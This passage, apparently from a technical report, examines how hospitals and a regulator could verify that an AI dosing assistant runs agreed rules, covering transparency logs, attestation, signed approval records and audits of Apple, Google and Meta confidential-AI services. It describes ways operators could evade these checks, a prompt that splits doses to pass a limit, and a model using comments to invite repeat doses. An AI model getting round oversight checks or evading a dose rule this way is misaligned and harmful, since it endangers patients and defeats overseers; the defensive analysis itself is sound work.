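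An overlap of one witness fails if that witness is dishonest, as the default settings of Valsorda's demonstration show. They list three witnesses, run by Google, the VPN company Mullvad and his own organisation, Geomys, and require two signatures. Geomys also runs the log. If it were dishonest, its witness could sign both versions, while Google's signed one and Mullvad's signed the other. Each version would then have the required two signatures without Google or Mullvad doing anything wrong. If monitors insisted on all three signatures while the default stayed at two, the overlap would be two witnesses, at least one of them honest. For the same reason, the dosing operator's own witness shouldn't count towards the quorum.

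Even without a split view, the operator could cheat by showing the regulator an old but genuine checkpoint from before d6, signed by every witness. The monitoring tool in Valsorda's first version had this gap. He recommends fixing it by checking when the witnesses signed. His log publishes a new checkpoint at least once a day even when nothing has changed, so a monitor can treat one more than a day old as suspicious.

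### Witness networks in 2026

Most of the public witnesses I could name for the dosing log are still test services. As of April 2026, Google had a development witness and a staging witness (staging is a rehearsal for normal service), and was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness, a staging witness, and a production witness with no launch date. In *The Navigli Staging Witness*, Geomys tells users to expect bugs, and the witness's outage alerts don't reach anyone's phone.

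Sigsum, a free-software project for logging signatures, has a built-in policy that relies on three production witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that the three companies have the same parent. That leaves three production witnesses under one owner and five test or staging witnesses from Google, IPng Networks and Geomys.

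A similar problem affects ArmoredWitness, a network of 15 small dedicated devices that custodians look after in different places. Transparency.dev describes the Google team that operates the devices as the single "reputational unit" behind the network. Signatures from all 15 would reassure a hospital that distrusted one of the custodians, but they would not reassure a hospital that distrusted Google.

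Web browsers may increase the supply of parties that check logs. Under the IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), each certificate authority keeps a log of what it issues, and each certificate carries signatures from cosigners, other parties that have checked the log. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome would take applications for test cosigners from July 2026. Only organisations that already run certificate authorities or logs accepted by Chrome can apply. They would check web certificates, and may have no interest in a hospital's dosing log.

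The dosing parties don't need to wait for any of this. The regulator, a university and a patients' organisation could each run a witness, using free software. They would have to keep their witnesses running, because if too few are available to meet the quorum, the operator can't publish a new version, even an urgent fix.

A log can fail even when its operator is honest. In 2025 a software bug put incorrect data into two entries of a certificate log run by IPng Networks. Nobody can correct an entry in an append-only list, so the company retired the log and started another. A dishonest dosing operator might use such a failure to drop some history. The contract should require the first entry of any replacement log to contain the last checkpoint of the old one.

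### What a monitor can recognise

Certificate Transparency works well partly because its logs are easy to monitor. A website's owner knows which certificates it has requested, so a program can flag any others that carry the site's name without anyone having to decide whether a certificate is good or bad.

In the dosing log, only d6 is nearly this easy to judge. The regulator compares two rule files and sees that a 10 has become a 20. To judge d5, the regulator has to rebuild the program and have someone read the source changes. The security fix in d1 may involve a large codebase that few people outside the operator understand.

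Nobody can find a fault in the rounded weights of d3 by reading them, so the regulator has to repeat the rounding or test the model. Anyone with access to the prompt in d4 can read it, but it may still mislead them. With 10 mg tablets, an instruction to "record each tablet on its own line" would split a 20 mg dose into two entries that each pass the limit, even though it sounds like ordinary bookkeeping.

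It is also less clear who would check the log. Google has a strong reason to look for false certificates issued in its name. Patients who would be harmed by a higher limit don't read logs, and the ward staff, who complained about interruptions, have less reason to object. Somebody has to pay the regulator to check, and a stream of trivial updates would make the regulator less attentive, just as weekly requantising would.

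Even a quick monitor detects a change only after it has been logged. If the operator logs d6 on a Friday evening and the regulator reads it on Monday, the wards will have had the 20 mg limit for a weekend. The log gives investigators a dated record of the change, which the operator can't deny. To stop the change from taking effect, the wards' computers would also have to check that the parties had approved the entry.

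### A log without attestation

The log contains only what the operator chose to submit, and it doesn't show which program a server has loaded. If the ward's computers didn't check what the server was running, the operator could run the 20 mg version without logging it, and the log would still end in d5 and show nothing wrong. xAI's prompts on GitHub had the same weakness.

The log becomes useful once the ward's computer combines it with remote attestation and requires an inclusion proof for the same manifest that the measurement covers. A changed rule file, program or model then has to appear in the log before any ward will use it. The special copy for the night staff in silent change D also has to appear there, provided their computers run the same check, and the regulator would see two manifests in use where it expected one.

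Two ways of cheating remain. A forged attestation report can name the manifest in d5 and come with a genuine inclusion proof. An operator can also return to version 1 without forging anything, because d0 is in the log too. Valsorda says that an inclusion proof doesn't show that an entry is the latest one.

### A common format for transparency claims

When an operator publishes its source code and logs its releases but keeps its model secret, outsiders have to work out from scattered documents what they can check. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026) propose a standard file for this information, the Transparency Metadata Interchange Format (TMIF), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*. All five work at Google, and Ben Laurie also worked on RFC 9162. The proposal is an internet-draft, a working document that expires on 5 December 2026 unless a newer version replaces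 it.

In a TMIF file, the operator lists the system's components. For each one it names the threats it has addressed, describes the protection, links to evidence such as source code or a log entry, and claims a level of transparency:

| Level | What the operator makes available |
|---|---|
| 1 | The compiled program |
| 2 | The compiled program, in a form that outsiders can run |
| 3 | The source code |
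| 4 | The source code, with a reproducible build |
| 5 | A formal proof of security properties |

The file also gives the lowest level found anywhere in the system. In the draft's example, one protection reaches level 4 and another only level 2, so the system gets a 2. The operator signs the file and sets an expiry date, after which verifiers must reject it. The draft's stated aim is falsifiability, meaning that someone independent would be likely to find out if a claim were false.

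The operator assigns its own levels, and the draft leaves an outside evaluator to confirm them. The scale is debatable because published source code gets level 3 even if nobody can connect it to the running program, while a compiled program that outsiders can run gets only level 2. For the dosing assistant, the compiled program would be more useful, since the regulator could compare its hash with the server's measurement.

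If the operator keeps the weights secret, they don't qualify for any level on the scale, because even level 1 requires publication. The draft mostly concerns privacy and limits transparency to the parts of a system that enforce the privacy policy. An operator could reasonably leave the model out, since protected hardware can keep patients' notes confidential whatever the model does. The operator could then truthfully claim level 4 for the whole system in its file, and a hospital reading it would not learn whether the model splits its doses.

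## Deciding which version counts as currently agreed

Premise 5, that the running version is the one now agreed, depends on what the parties have decided since approving version 1, which is still in the log. The ward's computer needs a reliable way to learn of those decisions.

### Logged, approved and current

A version of the dosing specification can have three separate properties. The operator has logged it if its manifest is in the transparency log. The parties have approved it if they accepted it under their agreed procedure. It is current if they have approved it and haven't replaced it. Three entries from the dosing log show the difference:

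| Entry | Logged | Approved | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| d0: version 1, with the 20 mg limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| d5: version 2, with the 10 mg limit and the latest program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| d6: the operator's own change back to 20 mg | Yes | No | No |

So far the regulator has published the measurement that a ward's computer should accept. An operator could instead publish the list of accepted measurements, much as Apple alone approves the software for its Private Cloud Compute servers. With that right, the dosing operator could raise the limit openly by changing it to 20 in the rule file, listing the new file accurately in a manifest, logging the manifest as d6, and signing a new list that included d6's measurement.

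Every earlier check would pass. The manifest would be complete, a rebuild would match, a genuine processor in an independent data centre would report the expected measurement, and the witnesses would all have signed the same log. The regulator could see the 20 as soon as it read d6, but the operator would have amended the rules by itself, and the wards would already be using the new version.

A list can also contain too many versions. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) warns that verifiers may keep accepting old versions with known weaknesses, and tells operators to phase these out promptly after an update. A list with the measurements of d0 to d5 would contain only approved versions, but the parties have replaced five of the six, and two of the replaced versions allow 20 mg.

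### A signed approval record

The parties can replace the operator's list with an approval record that needs signatures from two of the three. The record for d5 would be the sixth, since the parties have approved six manifests:

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The root hash of d5 | A later dispute about what the parties approved |
| Measurement | The value that a server running d5 reports | Approval of one version and use of another |
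| Number | 6 | A return to a record with a lower number |
| Replaces | The hash of record 5 | Two competing successors to the same record |
| Expires | 30 days after signing | Indefinite use of an outdated record |
| Signatures | Two from the hospital group, the regulator and the operator | Approval by the operator alone |

Software updaters already use most of these fields. The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, requires a minimum number of signatures, a version number and an expiry date. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (Moran, 2022) lists a sequence number, an expiry time and the digest of the preceding image among the fields for device software.

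The ward's computer stores the three parties' public keys and the last record it accepted. When it receives a record, it takes five steps:

1. It checks the signatures and counts each key only once, so the operator can't sign twice.
2. It rejects any record with a lower number than the one it has stored.
3. It rejects any record that has expired.
4. If the record is new, it checks that the "replaces" field matches the hash of the stored record. A computer that has been switched off for a month first fetches the records it missed, in order.
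5. It asks the server for an attestation report and compares the measurement with the one in the record.

Silent change E now fails. Record 1 still has valid signatures, but the ward's computer has already accepted record 6, so it rejects record 1. A newly installed computer has no stored record to compare with record 1, so it relies on the expiry date, and record 1 expired long ago.

The expiry date also limits a subtler version of the same trick. Suppose the parties signed record 2, which allows 20 mg, on 20 May and replaced it with record 3, which allows 10 mg, on 1 June. An operator that could keep news of record 3 from a ward could continue with 20 mg until 19 June, when record 2 expires. The Update Framework calls this a freeze attack and shortens it by having an automated process regularly sign a short-lived statement of which files are the latest. The regulator could run such a process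 daily, which would cut the exposure from 18 days to about one. The process needs a key on a connected computer, where it could be stolen, but a thief could use it only to prolong a freeze, not to approve d6.

The designer of a simpler system might leave out these regular signatures. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls them by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a narrow threat. In the dosing example, that threat is the operator's easiest way to cheat, so the extra work is justified. Expiry dates also require an accurate clock, so the hospitals should get the time from a source the operator doesn't control.

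The "replaces" field matters when signers make mistakes. Suppose the regulator and the hospital group sign a record 7 that lowers the limit to 5 mg for elderly patients. Someone else at the hospital group, unaware of this, signs a different record 7 with the operator for a software fix. The operator then writes record 8 to replace the second record 7. A ward that held the first record 7 and compared only the numbers would accept record 8 and lose the 5 mg limit. If the ward's computer checks the hash in the "replaces" field, it finds that record 8 follows a different record 7 and rejects it.

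Operators usually update servers a few at a time, so old and new versions run together for a while. The Confidential Computing Consortium allows for this. Record 6 could therefore list d4 as acceptable for two more days. If the parties want the 20 mg limit back, they can sign a new, higher-numbered record that contains the manifest of d0.

### Which two signatures

After the pharmacists' complaints, the hospital group's managers might willingly join the operator in signing a record that raises the limit to 20 mg. Under a plain two-of-three rule, that amendment is valid and the regulator can only object. If the law requires the regulator's consent, the rule should be the regulator's signature plus one of the other two.

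Making the regulator's signature mandatory also gives it a veto over renewals. It could stop the assistant in every ward by letting a record expire, deliberately or by oversight. The parties might prefer to require the regulator's signature for changes but accept any two signatures for renewing an unchanged manifest.

### Refusals, lost keys and urgent fixes

If the operator refuses to sign a stricter limit, the other two parties can sign it without the operator. They can't make the operator install the new version, but once the new record reaches the wards, ward computers will reject servers that still run the old version. The operator could respond by switching the assistant off. If two parties refuse to renew, the record expires and the wards lose the assistant. Starting each renewal ten days early would at least prevent accidental expiry.

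If the regulator loses its key, the other two parties can approve a replacement. The Update Framework requires enough signatures for such a change from the old set of keys and enough from the new set. A client that has missed several changes must follow them one at a time. But the same procedure would let the operator and the hospital group pretend that the regulator had lost its key and substitute one of their own. The contract should require the regulator to publicly confirm any replacement.

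If two parties lose their keys, nobody can approve anything, and technicians have to install new keys on every ward's computer. Theft of two keys is worse because the thief can approve any version. The Update Framework says safe recovery from a comparable theft is nearly impossible and advises keeping the most important keys offline.

Security fixes strain this arrangement most. Suppose that on a Saturday researchers publish a flaw in the software that runs the model, and a stranger could use it to read patients' notes. The operator has a fix by evening, but the regulator's reviewers return on Monday. The hospital group's duty manager could sign immediately, but probably can't judge the code. If duty managers always sign on trust, the operator has nearly sole control every weekend.

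The parties could switch the assistant off until Monday or agree on an emergency procedure in advance. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* similarly requires separate approval for any emergency access. In the dosing example, the operator and the hospital group could sign an emergency record that lasts 72 hours and changes only the manifest's line for the model-running software. The ward's computer can check that every other line matches d5.

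The new software could still alter a dose before it reaches the program that applies the rules, so the regulator should review it within the 72 hours. If the regulator does nothing, the emergency record expires. The wards can't go back to record 6, because it has a lower number, so they stop using the assistant until somebody decides.

### Refusal by the ward's computer

If a ward's computer only displays a warning, a busy nurse may ignore it. To prevent an unapproved system from giving advice, the computer must withhold the patient's notes from it. Engineers call this failing closed, and NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* mandates it for systems that protect model keys whenever the evidence or the policy doesn't match.

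The refusal depends on the checking software. If the operator supplies the ward's app, the operator can send out an update that skips the check. The same is true of a web page, because the browser downloads its code from the operator each time. The hospitals or the regulator should supply the checking program, and someone should review and rebuild it as carefully as the dosing program. They should also leave out any button that lets staff continue after a failed check. Wards will then sometimes lose the assistant over a harmless error, so they need enough pharmacists to manage without it.

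### Encrypted weights and the Weight Custody Manifest

Another way to stop an unapproved server is to keep it from running the model. The weights stay encrypted on disk, and a service called a key broker sends the decryption key only to a machine that attests to an approved measurement. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* both include such a service. In Confidential AI's system, a server that starts the approved software with different settings gets the encrypted weights but no key.

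In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which is still in preview. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, the manifest identifies the weights and contains a policy listing the approved measurements. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, sign it. The server sends the broker an attestation report that includes a temporary public key. If the measurement in the report is approved, the broker encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

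The broker also stores the identity of the manifest it trusts, because otherwise a server could present an older manifest whose signatures were still valid. Whoever can change this setting therefore decides which version is current. If the dosing operator ran the broker, it could again approve its own version. The regulator could run the broker instead, or the broker could run in a TEE with software that accepts only approval records with two signatures.

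OPAQUE designed WCM for a different conflict, in which model builders don't want customers to copy weights they run on their own servers. Siddique told Help Net Security that it "protects the model from the customer" (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). For the dosing parties, the operator is in the customer's position. The method restrains the operator only if another company built the model and the operator never had the weights unencrypted. An operator that trained the model can use its own copy. Any operator can also use another model that needs no key, so key release stops only some forms of silent change C.

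In Siddique's small demonstration of the policy check, the broker released a placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The demonstration used made-up attestation evidence and no real model. The reference software passes all 91 cases in the format's public test suite, which covers manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models.

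The suite tests the software's logic with synthetic certificates and leaves out the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Siddique says a pass is not independent certification. OPAQUE reports that it ran the real exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers, but a hospital would still need to test the machines it planned to use. The broker can't detect a signing key that an attacker has extracted from a chip, so an operator with forged reports could also get the model key.

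After the release, the server must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the server must stop answering and erase the key. With hourly renewal, the regulator could withdraw a faulty version and expect every server to stop within about an hour. This relies on the approved software to stop itself, and Siddique cautions that the reference code alone can't show that a server has erased the key from memory. The reviewers also need to look for any function that exports the weights, because a server with the approved measurement could use it.

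### Showing that no other copy serves users

An attestation report covers only the machine that produced it, so silent change D is hard to detect. The regulator could collect reports from a hundred approved servers without learning that the night staff use a different server with a 20 mg limit.

The other copy might even be on the same machine. Confidential AI found that two programs on one of its machines produced the same attestation, because the measurement covered only what the machine loaded at launch. Its engineers had to give each program its own identity before the key broker could tell them apart.

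The parties can't prove that no other copy exists, but they can prevent anyone from using one. If every ward's computer checks the approval record and the server's measurement, the night staff's computers will reject the 20 mg server. Every computer has to check, because if only the regulator and the day wards request attestation reports, the operator can see which computers never request one and send only those to the other server without risk of being caught.

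Devices too old to check a report should still request one, so that the operator can't tell which ones can check. Suppose each device has a one in ten chance of checking the report, and the operator sends 20 devices to the wrong server. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. This deters an operator that wants to redirect many users, but an operator that redirects a single device has a 90 per cent chance of going undetected.

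A hospital could instead check all traffic at a single gateway it runs, which is easier to maintain than software on 200 computers. But staff who use the assistant on their phones outside the hospital's network would bypass it.

Signed answers would work even without a check on the connection. Sharif's draft proposes tying a signing key to a particular running model and signing each output, partly to address the unannounced substitution of weaker models. If each approved server kept its key inside the TEE, the hospital's record system could reject any dose without a valid signature. An unapproved copy could still produce recommendations, but nobody could enter them in the patient's record. Nurses could still act on what they saw on the screen, so it should not show a recommendation until the system has checked the signature.

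The key broker's audit log can help count copies. If it shows twelve key releases to twelve known servers, and the operator never had the weights unencrypted, no other machine should be running that model. The log wouldn't reveal a server running a different model. None of these methods catches an approved program that treats night staff differently, because its measurement is the same everywhere. A reviewer would have to read the source to find that.

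### Who responds to a mismatch, and how fast

The Update Framework leaves the response to errors to whoever adopts it, because the right decision depends on the situation. The dosing parties therefore have to write their own rules. They could agree on responses like these:

| Finding | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The server's measurement isn't in the current record | The operator installed an update too early | The ward's computer refuses at once, and the operator explains within an hour |
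| The record has expired | A signer was away | The ward's computer refuses, and the other signers renew it the same day |
| The server offers a lower-numbered record | The operator missed one server during an update | The operator removes the server within an hour, and the regulator checks whom it served |
| The log contains an entry that no record approves | The operator logged a test version | The regulator asks about it on the next working day |
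| Two records have the same number | A signer made a mistake | The hospitals stop using the assistant until the parties settle which one counts |

To choose the right row, staff need to know which check failed. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* asks verifiers to give a reason with each decision and to record the policy version in the audit log. The ward's computer should send this information directly to the hospital group and the regulator. If it went only to the operator's help desk, the operator would decide whether anyone else heard about the failure, even though it is the party under suspicion.

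Speed matters most where no computer refuses automatically. Suppose the wards receive 30 recommendations a day between 10 and 20 mg. If a higher limit goes unnoticed from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 75 of them will go through without a pharmacist. The hospitals can stop using the assistant within minutes, but a formal order from the regulator may take weeks, so the contract should let the hospitals stop first and argue later without paying a penalty.

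The ward's computer should also save the attestation report, its own nonce, the approval record and the log's checkpoint, so that other people can check the signatures without relying on the ward's account. After a failed check, doctors will need to review every dose the assistant recommended since the last successful one. That may involve a few patients if the computer checks at each new connection, or hundreds if it checks once a month.

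## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a deployed system that combines the methods

Since 2024, iPhones have worked similarly to the hypothetical ward computer that refuses unapproved servers. An iPhone runs small AI tasks itself and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a fleet of servers that Apple designed so that only the user can read a request. Before sending anything, the phone checks the servers' attestation reports against a public log. Apple's 2024 post *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design.

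### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email thread, and the phone needs a larger model than it can run.

1. The phone puts together a request containing the prompt, the model it wants and some settings.
2. It contacts Apple through a relay that another company runs, so Apple doesn't see its internet address. It also presents a single-use credential instead of a name. Apple signed the credential without seeing it, so it can later recognise the signature but can't tell who the user is.
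3. A load balancer, which shares out the work, offers the phone a small selection of servers that are probably free. It knows nothing about the user that could influence the choice.
4. The phone checks the servers. Each needs a certificate for a key rooted in its own security chip, and its measurements must match a software release in the public log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. A server running unlisted software can't decrypt it, and neither can the load balancer.
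6. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

Step 5 also defeats a server that relays an honest server's report, because it lacks the key to decrypt the request.

### Apple's five requirements

| Requirement | What Apple promises | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it | Each restart replaces the keys that encrypt the server's data |
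| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not staff policy | A server runs only code that Apple has signed for that particular machine |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's engineers can't bypass the protections, even during an outage | The servers have no remote shell, debugging mode or general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't reach a chosen user's data without attacking the system broadly | The relay and credential hide the user, and only a few servers can decrypt each request |
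| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check the promises and confirm that the servers run the software they checked | Apple logs every release and publishes its software |

Non-targetability is Apple's answer to silent change D, in which the operator sends some users to a different copy. The hospitals could do something similar by sending every ward's requests through a relay that removes the ward's name. But the operator would still know when each request arrived, so it could apply the 20 mg limit to everyone who asked after midnight.

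Apple's threat model includes an attacker with physical access to a server, which Intel and AMD exclude from theirs. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Since 2025 Apple has also published quarterly reports from an independent auditor. The reports cover how Apple prepares and protects the servers, but Apple notes that the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services.

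### What Apple publishes

Apple promises to put the measurements of all PCC code in the log and to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or when it releases related software updates, if that is sooner. A new version could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders can examine it. If a dosing operator had the same allowance and the wards received 30 recommendations a day between 10 and 20 mg, about 2,700 would go through without a pharmacist in those 90 days.

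*Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the research tools Apple released in October 2024. The main tool, the Virtual Research Environment, runs the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can list the releases, verify the log's consistency, download and modify the programs, and send requests to demonstration models. Apple offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that attestation doesn't cover.

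Apple publishes source code only for selected components, under a limited-use licence. These components include the program that builds and checks attestations, the phone software that enforces the log check, and a filter on what the servers may log. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild a whole release from source and compare hashes, as the regulator does with the dosing program.

They can examine the compiled programs that the servers run, which avoids the question of whether a program came from the published source. This is slow because machine code is much harder to read than source. A reviewer might spot a halved dose comparison in an afternoon of reading source, but it could stay hidden for months in machine code.

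### A file that attestation didn't cover

Drinor Selmanaj, a researcher at the security company Sentry, used the Virtual Research Environment to find a serious flaw. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the program that sets up a server at start-up didn't properly check where it was writing downloaded files. An attacker with a privileged position on the network could use this to place files on the server with full administrator rights, and the files remained after the server began normal work.

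Selmanaj used such a file to send some of the server's logs to his own machine. The logs included each request's time and token count, but the published work didn't show any theft of prompt text, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026). He ran the whole experiment in the research environment, not on servers that handle users' requests. Apple paid him $150,000 and fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3.

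The most important result for outside verification was that a tampered server and a clean one looked the same in every attestation field he could inspect. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* explained that attestation covers the installed software but not files added by another route. If the 10 mg limit were in such a file, someone could raise it to 20 mg and the ward's computer would still accept the server. Premise 1, that the published hash covers everything that determines the rules, would then be false.

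The discovery also counts in Apple's favour, because Selmanaj found the flaw with tools that Apple had given to the public. But phones could not detect the flaw, so they depended on a skilled person deciding to look at that part of the software.

### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that new Apple Intelligence workloads would run on Google's cloud, using the first PCC servers not built on Apple's own hardware. The servers use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five requirements stay the same.

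Apple operates the service but Google holds the machines, so tampering with the hardware would require someone at Google. This gives users some protection against Apple, which can't open the servers itself. But Apple also has to guard against Google, and it added two measures to do so.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. A processor that Google bought elsewhere and tampered with shouldn't be in the ledger, so a report from it shouldn't count. Apple acts as the custodian, and the ledger serves as its list of certified processors. Apple calls the ledger cryptographically verifiable but doesn't say in the announcement whether outsiders can read it.

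For any component that could leak user data if someone compromised it, Apple also roots the software attestation in at least two independent vendors. InfoQ (2026) infers that an attacker who compromised Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone couldn't break the chain of trust. That is plausible if both vendors vouch for the same software and not for different parts of a server, but Apple doesn't say which vendors cover which component. Google hosts the machines, so if its Titan chip is one of the two roots, it would need only one other party's help to break the chain.

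The two-vendor rule applies to leaks, so it doesn't cover a component that could change the model's answers without sending any data out. Apple had no reason to extend the rule to such components in a privacy design, but the dosing parties would care about them most.

Apple also said that the Google Cloud servers would move "gradually" towards the complete set of protections during a summer preview. It didn't list the missing protections, so users couldn't tell from the announcement which protections applied to a request sent in July.

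Later that June, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI systems on four levels at a conference, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 relies mostly on the operator's policies. Level 1 adds measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs, and level 2 adds public verification and protection against targeting. Level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware and against side channels, such as timing, that leak information indirectly. The scale measures how hard it is to misuse a user's data, so a system could reach level 3 without any agreed rules for its answers.

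Apple promised an updated Security Guide and details of a research programme for the new servers later in 2026, along with access to live servers in a research mode. ConductAtlas, a document-tracking service, has copied an undated contents list of the guide. The list has chapters on agents, image generation and home-video analysis, but none named for Google Cloud.

### What remains Apple's decision

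Apple devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved, even when it runs on Google's machines, and no regulator or user group signs that software. The dosing operator had the same power when it could sign its own list of accepted measurements. If Apple logged a release that kept users' data for a week, researchers could eventually find the change, but they couldn't stop phones from using the release.

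Apple also supplies the software that does the checking. An iOS update could remove the log check from every iPhone, much as the dosing operator could send out a ward app that skipped it. Researchers can examine iOS, so they would probably notice a change sent to everyone. The design post names no outside witnesses for the log, so to rule out a split view, researchers have to compare their copies of the log with what other people's phones receive.

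All five requirements concern privacy. Apple could replace the model with one that wrote slanted summaries and still meet every requirement. Suppose the dosing operator built its service on the same plan, acting as Apple does. The five silent changes would then turn out as follows:

- A: If the 10 mg limit is part of the measured software, raising it to 20 requires a new log entry. If it is a setting that the operator can change while the server runs, it may not. Apple's guide has a chapter on settings of this kind.
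- B: The altered program needs a new log entry, and its compiled form must be public within 90 days. Someone then has to find the halved comparison in machine code.
- C: PCC protects its model files against alteration, but outsiders try out the software with demonstration models, so they wouldn't see how a replacement behaved. If the app on the ward's computer adds the instruction to split doses to each request, the servers' log won't record the change at all.
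- D: The relay makes it hard to pick out the night staff, except by the time of their requests.
- E: The operator decides which releases the ward's computers accept, so it can choose to keep accepting version 1.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for phone features on Google's own AI chips (TPUs), and its other servers run in AMD's protected virtual machines. One of those servers filters the model's answers for compliance with Google's policies, so it is a rough counterpart to the dosing assistant's checking program.

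Security consultants at NCC Group reviewed Google's system between April and September 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* how a phone decides whether to trust a server. The phone holds a fixed public key. Google's internal key service uses the matching private key for a server only after Borg Prime, which manages tasks across Google's network, has verified the server's attestation.

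So a Google service checks Google's servers and reports to the phone that they passed, whereas an iPhone compares the measurements with the public log itself. Google's design protects users against a single dishonest employee, like the one who edited Grok's prompt, because several teams manage the separate parts. But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that Google could still expose users' data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization".

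They consider this unavoidable, since Google designs the chips that process the data and could build in a way to extract it. The known methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for AI models. Their argument is sound for the chips, but it doesn't explain why Google alone should verify the attestation. Apple also designs its own chips, and its phones still verify the attestation.

Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any traffic. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) presents this as a first step. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases and to make more code available. At the time of the audit, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether a component was compromised.

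### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in TEEs so that Meta can't read the messages. Meta (2025) requires that any attempt to weaken this protection either make the system fail closed or become publicly discoverable.

Unlike Apple, Meta has another company keep its logs. According to NCC Group (2025), which also audited this system, Cloudflare maintains the logs of signed TEE images and of hashes of the model's prompts. Meta would probably need Cloudflare's help to create a split view.

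The prompt hashes are the closest any of the three companies comes to logging an AI system's instructions. If xAI had logged prompt hashes in May 2025, and Grok's servers had rejected unlogged prompts, the edit that made Grok talk about South Africa would have left a dated public entry. Outsiders would have seen that the prompt had changed but not how, unless xAI also published the text.

| | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
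|---|---|---|---|
| What the log contains | Measurements of all server code | Hashes of the server programs | Signed TEE images and hashes of prompts |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| Who hides the user's address | An outside relay | Cloudflare and Fastly | Fastly |
| Outside scrutiny | Public research tools, bounties, and audits of server preparation | NCC Group audit | Audits by NCC Group and Trail of Bits |

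### What the auditors found

Auditors reported the most problems in Meta's system. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity, and NCC Group found 21, according to heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection*. NCC Group's review of Google's system produced 11 findings, three medium, four low and four informational. The totals don't show which service is safer, because the audits had different scopes. The Google review, for example, left out the AMD-based platform that runs several of the servers. Two audits of one system may also report the same problem.

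One of the high-severity findings at Meta was that remote attestation lacked guarantees of freshness, which the ward's computer gets from its nonce.

Google's system had a small fault that a canonical encoding would have prevented. Its instructions for calculating one identifier were to join three names with single spaces and hash the result. If names can contain spaces, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie". Anderson and colleagues thought the practical impact was minimal.

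The auditors had to trust Google on some points. They lacked the access to test for themselves whether a crashing program left a copy of users' data behind, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs. They also looked only briefly at more than 370 internal services that the servers were allowed to contact. Hospitals that pay for an audit of the dosing assistant should ask for direct access to the machines, since the operator chooses what appears on a shared screen.

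Reviewers of all three systems worried about inputs that the checks might not cover. Selmanaj's file at Apple was one such input. Anderson and colleagues couldn't tell whether some of Google's programs depended on configuration files missing from its log. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. Before launch, the audit found flaws that undermined WhatsApp's privacy model, and Trail of Bits reports that Meta patched them.

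Before the dosing parties approve a manifest, an auditor could record every file and setting that a dosing server reads, from start-up to its first recommendation, and compare that record with the eight lines. Anything missing from those lines would need its own line or a reason why it can't affect a dose. The auditor would have to repeat this for each new version.

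## From running the rules to obeying them

Even if the auditor finds nothing missing from the manifest and every ward's computer accepts the server it reaches, the dosing assistant can still break the 10 mg rule. The checking program doesn't read the comments, so the model can use them to invite the nurse to repeat a 10 mg dose.

In that case the agreed rules run, but the system doesn't follow them, so premise 6 is false. How often that happens depends on whether the rules are a few lines of ordinary code, a filter trained on examples, or behaviour that the model learned in training.

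### Signed evidence for one answer

A ward's computer checks a server when it connects, but after an accident the hospital will ask about one particular recommendation. The protected program can provide evidence by hashing the question x together with the answer r,

d = H(x, r),

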